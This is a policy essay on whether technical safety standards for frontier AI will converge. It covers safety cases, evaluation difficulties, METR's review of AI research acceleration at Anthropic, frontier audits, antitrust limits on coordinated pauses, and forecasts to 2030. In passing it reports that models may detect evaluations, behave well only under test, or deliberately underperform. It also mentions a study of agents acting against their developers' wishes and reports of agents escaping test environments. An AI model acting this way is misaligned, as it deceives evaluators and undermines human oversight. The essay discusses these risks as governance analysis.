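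Anthropic and Google DeepMind both refer to safety cases or similar arguments in their frameworks. Anthropic's current policy recommends that, for each threshold, a developer "make a strong argument" that catastrophic harm won't result. The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research priority in 2024, and its researchers have since written templates, including one for arguing that a model isn't capable enough to help much with a cyberattack.

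Safety engineers think AI safety cases leave out much of the method. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) notes that engineers begin a safety case when they start designing a system and maintain it until they retire the system. AI developers mostly write theirs when the model is ready for release. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and test flights only confirm this. By contrast, an AI safety case may show only that the company tested the model and found nothing wrong.

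Feakins and colleagues also criticise one template because it gives evidence for the claim that a system poses no risk of a new kind of cyberattack, but doesn't explain how the evidence supports the claim. A reader can't tell why a low score on a particular test should rule out an attack. They also warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes the document to justify a decision it has already made. This is the same problem as decoupling in management system standards.

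Ziosi and colleagues have a more basic doubt, because engineers developed safety cases for mature technologies with familiar dangers, and a safety case can't cover a danger that nobody has identified. Starting the case earlier, as Feakins and colleagues recommend, would help with dangers that developers can foresee, such as dangerous material in the training data, but less with abilities that surprise them after training. Somebody still has to decide what counts as a good argument, and Anthropic concedes in its policy that developers may disagree widely on this.

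### Why tests are hard to standardise

A laboratory can test the strength of a steel bar the same way for decades, but the results of AI model tests depend much more on how the tester runs them. Rewording a question slightly can change the score, and a model does better with more attempts, more computing time or better software tools. In 2024 Anthropic found that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or keeping the best of several answers. OpenAI treats a single test result as a lower bound on what its model can do, because users may later find better ways to draw out the model's abilities.

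A public test can also become useless within months, once models solve nearly all of its tasks or have seen its questions in training. A high score then no longer shows the limits of a model's ability. Tests are most useful for showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, and this becomes harder as models improve. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but said that ruling this out required assessments "more subjective than we would like".

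Models may also recognise a test. Volkswagen's diesel cars cut their emissions when their software detected an official test, and a model that behaves well only under evaluation would produce similarly misleading results. OpenAI's framework places this ability in its lowest tier for loss of control, where a model may understand, if prompted, that it is being evaluated, and may subtly underperform if instructed to. Anthropic's policy warns that AI may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". Publishing a standard test in full would make it easier for models to recognise, but keeping it secret would make the results harder for outsiders to check.

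### What happened when outsiders measured one threshold

The companies' wording is most similar for the threshold on AI that speeds up AI research. Anthropic considers it crossed if AI has doubled the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have before. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, tried to measure this in the autumn of 2026.

METR's staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, held about 15 interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, computing power and staff numbers, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They measured progress mainly with Anthropic's version of a public index that combines many test scores, and compared the rate since October 2025 with the earlier rate.

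| Method | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models on the index | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Same, with other reasonable choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers on the index | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgment | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not be surprising |

The threshold is 2, and the estimates fall on both sides of it. METR also had to judge how much of the increase came from AI rather than other causes, such as extra computing power. It guessed about 80%, and called this substantially uncertain. So the companies could agree on the wording of a threshold and still disagree about whether a model had crossed it.

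Anthropic's public report in August said that AI was speeding up the company's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version called it plausible that the company had exceeded that factor overall, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, because of what it expected from future models.

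Readers can't check most of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster. That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one, since faster progress elsewhere is part of the risk METR was assessing. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether they affected its findings, so the public at least knows how much it has to take on trust.

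Redaction need not be this heavy. Earlier in 2026 METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk that AI agents inside those companies might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions it notes, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. The evidence on the pace of research is probably more sensitive than the pilot's evidence, because it can reveal how a company builds its models.

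Outside review can also expose weak evidence. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that an earlier Anthropic report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automated research. Part of the evidence was a survey of how people used the model, and METR thought its small sample and the way its questions were framed made the results nearly useless for judging overall risk.

### Could auditors do for AI what they do for accounts?

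Financial auditors read confidential records and publish a conclusion that investors can rely on. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes similar audits for AI developers. Auditors would check a company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and the industry's best practice. They would examine the whole company, because a model that is never released can still do harm if it is stolen or used internally.

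Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance and recommend the first as a starting point for all frontier developers. It matches the best current practice, in which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mainly assess one system. At the second level, which Brundage and colleagues want the most advanced companies to reach soon, auditors see more private information and take less on trust. The highest level would let auditors rule out significant deception by the company. The top two levels aren't yet feasible.

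Several of the proposals respond to known weaknesses in financial audit. A company normally chooses and pays its own auditor, as it does for ISO certificates. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors disclose their financial ties, work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a favourable opinion, and wait before moving between audit firms and developers. They also want research into other ways of paying auditors. Ziosi and colleagues report similar problems in AI assessments, where some developers have chosen the assessor, set the scope and kept the power to block bad results.

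Brundage and colleagues also want an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which supervises the auditors of American listed companies. The new body would be a non-profit that could revoke an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

METR's work at Anthropic met some of these conditions. METR had deep access to the company and took no payment apart from free use of Anthropic's models for the work. Anthropic's policy also bars reviewers with a financial interest in the company. But Anthropic selects the reviewers, with the approval of the trust that helps govern it. Its policy automatically requires a full outside review only when a report covers highly capable models and has significant redactions. The trust can request a review of any report, though that review may be private or cover only part of the report. Anthropic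 calls the arrangement an experiment because "there are no well-established organizations or procedures for this sort of practice".

An audit of an AI model would be harder than an audit of accounts because a company can change a model at any time, while accounts describe a year that has ended. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each audit to state the conditions under which its conclusions hold, and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

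The other difference is that AI auditors have no common standard to audit against. A financial auditor checks a company's books against IFRS or US GAAP, which the company did not write. An AI auditor has laws that leave most of the detail to the company, and the company's own policy, which it can relax. Outside certification had no discernible effect on average emissions or accidents under the chemical industry's Responsible Care program, whose codes required little. Better auditors could make AI companies' claims more trustworthy, but they can't make a weak safety framework stricter.

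## What do those drivers predict for technical AI safety standards?

Auditors of AI developers would have a firmer basis for their work if the developers shared a standard. The drivers found in other fields favour a common vocabulary and one leading international management standard, alongside a separate European text for legal compliance. The drivers conflict on technical tests and thresholds. The small number of frontier developers makes one undemanding standard possible, while rival legal systems, commercial secrecy and fast-changing tests favour several.

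In the table, "one" means a driver favours a single standard, and "several" means it favours rival standards. "Weak" means the driver has little effect or there is too little evidence to judge. The ratings are judgments, like those for the older fields.

| Driver | Shared concepts | Management requirements | Tests and thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside power requires it | Weak | Several | Several |
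| Strong network benefits | One | One | Weak while results stay secret |
| Concentrated industry | One | Weak | One |
| One accepted standard-setter | One | One, except under EU law | Several |
| Lenient or general wording | One | One | One, if it requires little |
| Auditors or a profession profit | Weak | One | Weak |
| Even exposure to scandal | Weak | Weak | One |

### What each driver favours

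A mandate leads to one standard only if the authority names a particular text. The EU has recognised EN 18286 for quality management, American state laws accept several frameworks, and China writes its own rules for AI services. In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for mandatory testing and auditing of frontier models and for a power to block unsafe releases, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objected that a regulator would handicap the United States because China "will not adopt the same constraints" (Fortune, 2026). If his view prevails, American law is unlikely to name any text soon.

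Network benefits are easiest to see for standards on concepts and management. Regulators can read every company's report more easily if "baseline" and "safety margin" always mean the same thing, and buyers in many countries can recognise one ISO certificate. A shared test would also let outsiders compare models, but only if they could see and trust the results. Brundage and colleagues write that no existing mechanism can confirm AI companies' safety claims with confidence. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) adds that developers' evaluation methods differ so much that reviewers struggle to reproduce the evidence or compare models against an industry baseline.

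Industry concentration matters most for tests, because only a few companies train frontier models, whereas companies in every industry may need an AI management system. In September 2026 an OpenAI executive said the company had been working on safety with Google DeepMind and Anthropic for several weeks (Kitson, 2026, *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety*). Developers also wrote the first safety frameworks themselves, which makes a common minimum more likely, as in electronics. But clothing brands also started with their own codes, and that industry still ended up divided.

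ISO and IEC are the obvious standard-setters for concepts and management, but nobody has that position for frontier tests. OpenAI has called for the United States to lead an international effort, which would also cover AI systems that improve themselves (The News International, *OpenAI calls for US to take lead in global efforts*, 2026). OpenAI's proposal, *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, calls for "complementary" national and international standards, common measurements and shared procedures for reporting incidents. National standards would therefore remain. The proposal followed talks between the United States and China (Curi, *Ahead of Sam Altman's UN address, OpenAI proposes new ways*, 2026), but China may be reluctant to accept American leadership.

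General wording makes agreement on concepts and management easier. A test has to be specific, and developers may disagree even about what to measure. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits based partly on perplexity, as Stanciuc (2026), in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*, reported. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and its logarithm is an average:

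log-perplexity = total surprise at the text ÷ number of tokens

Log-perplexity is lower when a model assigns higher probability to the tokens, or word fragments, in the text it reads, so better models have lower log-perplexity. Pachocki expects new transformative capabilities when it reaches roughly 0.68 to 0.7.

A limit on surprise per token is hard to apply across companies because they divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word than OpenAI. Suppose two companies' models predict the same passage equally well, each with a total surprise of 900 units. If one company divides the passage into 1,300 tokens, its model scores 0.69, inside Pachocki's range. If the other divides it into 1,800, its model scores 0.50 and appears to have passed the limit long ago. Measuring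 surprise per character would remove this difference, but the companies would still have to agree on a passage and keep it out of their training data. Pachocki also proposed using other measurements, so the problem doesn't rule out his idea.

Auditors have a stronger commercial reason to promote management standards than tests of frontier models. A certifier that already visits a firm for ISO 9001 can also sell it an ISO/IEC 42001 audit. Few organisations can evaluate these models, and METR charged no fee for its work at Anthropic.

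Shared exposure to scandal seems to be bringing AI developers together. In *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, Siddiqui (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, discussed coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals after resignations, warnings from former researchers and reports of AI agents breaking out of their test environments. Accidents also brought chemical companies together, though the code they adopted required little.

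### When would a bloc give up its own text?

Suppose the United States, the EU and China each have their own text for testing frontier models. The numbers here are illustrative, because nobody has measured the benefits of sharing a text. The American text covers 50% of the worldwide network, the Chinese 30% and the European 20%. As before, *b* is the network benefit, and the fit gap *d* is the extra value a bloc gets from its own text.

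The switching threshold used for individual firms assumes that a user moves alone. A government that changes its law moves the whole bloc, so companies inside the bloc keep the benefit of sharing a standard with one another. If the bloc's own share is *w* and the other text's share is *s*, staying is worth *d* + *bw* and switching is worth *b*(*s* + *w*). The bloc switches only when

*b* > *d*/*s*.

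| Decision | Fit gap (*d*) | Other text's share (*s*) | Network benefit needed (*b*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU adopts the American text | 2 | 50% | Above 4 |
| China adopts the American text | 4 | 50% | Above 8 |
| China adopts the American text after the EU has | 4 | 70% | Above 5.7 |
| United States adopts the European text | 2 | 20% | Above 10 |

If *b* is 3, all three texts survive. If it is 5, only the EU gives up its text. If it is 6, the EU's switch is enough to make China switch too. The United States needs the strongest reason to switch because it has the largest network, which is similar to its position in accounting.

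The fit gap depends on what the text covers. For a shared vocabulary it might be only 0.5, and the EU would adopt the American terms if *b* exceeded 1. For thresholds that decide whether a company may release a model, a government may see its own text as a matter of national security, and the gap could be too large for any plausible network benefit to overcome.

Mutual acceptance of audits would make separate texts easier to keep. If the EU could get half the benefit of the American network without changing its text, it would switch only if *b* exceeded 8, rather than 4. Developers can also comply with more than one text, as OpenAI already aims to do.

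### Competition law makes strict agreements risky

Frontier developers are competitors, so they take a legal risk when they agree on limits. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but they treat some kinds as automatically illegal, including agreements between competitors to limit output. Felstead (2026) warns in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that a court could treat a joint pause in AI development as automatically illegal too.

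The legal risk depends on how developers design the pause. Felstead discusses a scheme by the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under it, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities stops work on that model and tells the other developers, who stop work on similar models until the danger has been dealt with. If each company decides for itself whether to stop, there is no agreement and little risk. A formal agreement carries the most risk. Separate contracts with the same auditor fall in between, because one company's failed test would still restrict the others. Notification, verification and penalties would make a pause more effective, but they would also help a plaintiff prove that the companies had an agreement.

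Safety may not be a sufficient defence in an antitrust case. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that their ban on competitive bidding was justified because price competition would endanger the public. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with frontier AI because its risks could be catastrophic and would fall on outsiders. But a company that loses such a case can owe three times the damage, and states can sue even if federal officials decide not to. A September 2026 lawsuit accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google of an illegal agreement to slow AI development, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026).

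European law has a similar ban, with fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide turnover. Hua and Belfield (2021), in *AI & Antitrust*, examined 14 kinds of cooperation between AI companies under EU law, including standard-setting. They concluded that designing the cooperation carefully should avoid serious problems.

Companies that agree on definitions, test methods or a reporting format can still develop and sell what they like, but an agreement not to release models above some threshold limits output. Competition law therefore discourages companies from agreeing on the strictest part of a safety standard, and cautious companies may agree on how to measure models without agreeing on limits.

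Developers have asked Congress and regulators for a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", an attempt to keep out competitors (Law360, *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*). *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request a ruse. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), doubts the sincerity of companies that ask for safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once (Law360, *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*). Some senators were more sympathetic and tried to add a narrow exemption to the annual defence bill (Gold, 2026, *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*).

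Official antitrust guidance looks more likely than an exemption. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a question on this for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption, but many wanted guidance. One thought a standard-setting organisation could work under current law. Another warned that industries have often used safety as cover for anticompetitive standards. The Justice Department and the FTC are already updating their guidelines on cooperation between competitors, last issued in 2000, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026).

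Felstead argues that a law requiring developers to stop at a defined threshold would remove most of the problem, because companies that obey a legal duty are not conspiring. Even if all developers want a strict common standard, they may therefore need a statute to get it.

### What researchers have predicted

Before the current safety frameworks existed, Cihon, Maas and Kemp used the history of international institutions to ask whether one global body should govern AI (*Should Artificial Intelligence Governance be Centralised?*, 2020). They saw advantages in central authority and in avoiding duplicate work, but expected such a body to be slow. In 1947, 19 countries negotiated a 26% tariff cut in 8 months, while in the trade round that began in 1986, 125 parties took 91 months to agree on 38%. Cihon, Maas and Kemp thought AI negotiations would be especially difficult because a few states have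 much larger stakes than the rest and companies know more than governments.

Cihon and colleagues also described a trade-off between participation and strictness. The 2015 Paris climate agreement, for example, imposed few legal obligations so that the United States could join without Senate approval. Cihon and colleagues predicted that AI governance would stay fragmented for the time being, and so far it has. But they were writing about intergovernmental bodies, and private standard-setters can sometimes move faster.

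von Ingersleben-Seip (2023), in *Competition and cooperation in artificial intelligence standard setting*, noticed that American and Chinese experts readily worked together on technical AI standards, while governments were much less willing to cooperate on ethical ones. She explained the difference by who belongs to the standard-setting organisation, what issues it covers and what kind of strategic "game" its members are playing. Later events broadly fit her account. China adopted the text of ISO/IEC 42001 but wrote its own rules on what chatbots may say. Thresholds for frontier models combine technical measurement with a political decision about acceptable danger, so on her account experts might agree on how to measure a capability while governments disagree about the limit.

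More recent work looks for ways for several standards to coexist. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) cites a dataset of more than 1,400 international standards on AI and related subjects, and reports that companies are unsure which rules to follow or whom to hire to check their compliance. It draws on cases from nanotechnology to the internet and recommends agreeing early on definitions and measurements and using certification as a "unifying layer". The coffee labels took a similar approach and still competed with one another.

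Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, favour voluntary private standards over traditional regulation. They expect private standards to adapt faster and cross borders more easily, and think competition between standards will show which practices work. They accept that industry can capture the standard-setting process, and that detailed specifications become obsolete sooner than general ones. The last point supports the expectation that tests will be harder to unify than management rules.

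### Is AI too different for these precedents?

Two accounting standards can coexist without anyone dying, and forestry's weaker standards improved over years of public comparison, but a badly controlled AI model could do irreversible harm before anyone had time to learn from it. Governments also see frontier AI as a source of military power, so arms control may be a better comparison than coffee or clothing. The technology changes faster than committees can write standards, and a model may detect that it is being tested. With so few developers, one chief executive or president could decide the outcome, whatever happened in industries with thousands of firms.

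Many of these differences make a driver stronger or weaker without reversing it. Military value increases the fit gap between blocs, and rapid change makes detailed texts less useful. Some features of AI also have precedents. Five payment card companies agreed on security rules against criminals who keep changing their methods, and chemical accidents killed people who had no dealings with the companies responsible. Companies and governments still have reasons to prefer rules that cost them little and preserve their authority.

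This reply is weaker when harm is irreversible. If the first serious failure could be catastrophic, a process that improves standards after each scandal is not good enough, even if it is the most likely one. The precedents would also be poor guides if governments took direct control of frontier development or signed a treaty with inspections, since nothing comparable happened in the ten fields.

### Forecasts and signs to watch

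These forecasts run to the end of 2030. The percentages are rough judgments based on the comparison with other fields, not results from the model.

| Forecast | Confidence |
|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 has more certificates than any other AI management standard, and the EU keeps a separate text for legal compliance | 85% |
| Regulators in the United States and the EU use largely the same definitions for reporting tests of frontier models | 60% |
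| Leading American developers share a written minimum for testing | 55% |
| One text for tests and thresholds dominates in the United States, the EU and China | 5% |

Some events would change these odds.

| Sign | What would probably follow | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| A US federal statute names one text for frontier tests | That text dominates in the United States within three years | 85% |
| American and EU regulators accept each other's audits | Both keep their own texts for at least five more years | 80% |
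| Insurers or large buyers demand one certificate | Most frontier developers obtain it within three years | 75% |
| The public blames a serious accident on the whole industry | Leading American developers publish a common minimum within two years | 75% |

A statute that accepts any recognised framework, as the Texas law does, could let several standards survive. The EU would probably keep its own standard even if a law elsewhere named a single one.

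Brundage and colleagues focus largely on developed Western countries and expect that extending audits to China will be difficult, so the United States and the EU are more likely to accept each other's audits first.

Governments could require AI suppliers to hold a certificate, as many did with ISO 9001. They would probably choose one that auditors can already issue, such as ISO/IEC 42001. Requiring it would do little to unify tests for dangerous capabilities.

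After an accident, developers would have a common reputation to repair, but they might also blame one another. If one company's carelessness were obvious, its rivals might prefer to advertise their own stricter rules. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, from 30 November 2026, offers a starting point for shared safety standards. Competitors may hesitate to accept OpenAI's text, and a joint text from several developers would be stronger evidence of convergence than OpenAI's alone.

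### Would one standard be desirable?

In *Competition in AI Regulation*, Howell (2024) considers rapid convergence on a single global set of AI rules the worst possible outcome, because nobody knows yet which rules will work best. She wants several sets to compete. She argues, for example, that strict EU broadband rules led to less and later investment in new networks than looser American rules did. Cihon and colleagues are more open to central institutions, but they also warn that locking in a bad institution could be worse than fragmentation.

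The case for common standards rests partly on trade and clarity. Kerry (2024) notes in *Small yards, big tents* that different national standards can become trade barriers, while shared ones help companies comply across borders. At a round table on AI cooperation, more than 40% of participants chose standards when asked which of six international channels most needed cooperation.

Competition can reveal the best standard only if people can see how well each one works. Buyers could compare broadband services within a few years, but catastrophic AI failures would be rare, and companies keep much of the safety evidence secret. A lax standard could look adequate for years, and its failure could also harm people in countries that had chosen a stricter one.

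On the other hand, rival governments and companies might be able to agree only on a weak standard. A single set of tests is also risky because if its questions leaked into training data, every developer's results would become unreliable at once. Evaluators with different private tests could still catch what one of them missed.

Shared definitions, baselines and reporting formats would bring most of the benefits of comparison with little risk of locking in a bad test. A binding minimum for safeguards and outside review would also protect people in countries with weaker rules. Above that minimum, several organisations could develop competing tests. Regulators would then need technical staff and access to confidential evidence to judge whether different tests measured the same danger equally well.
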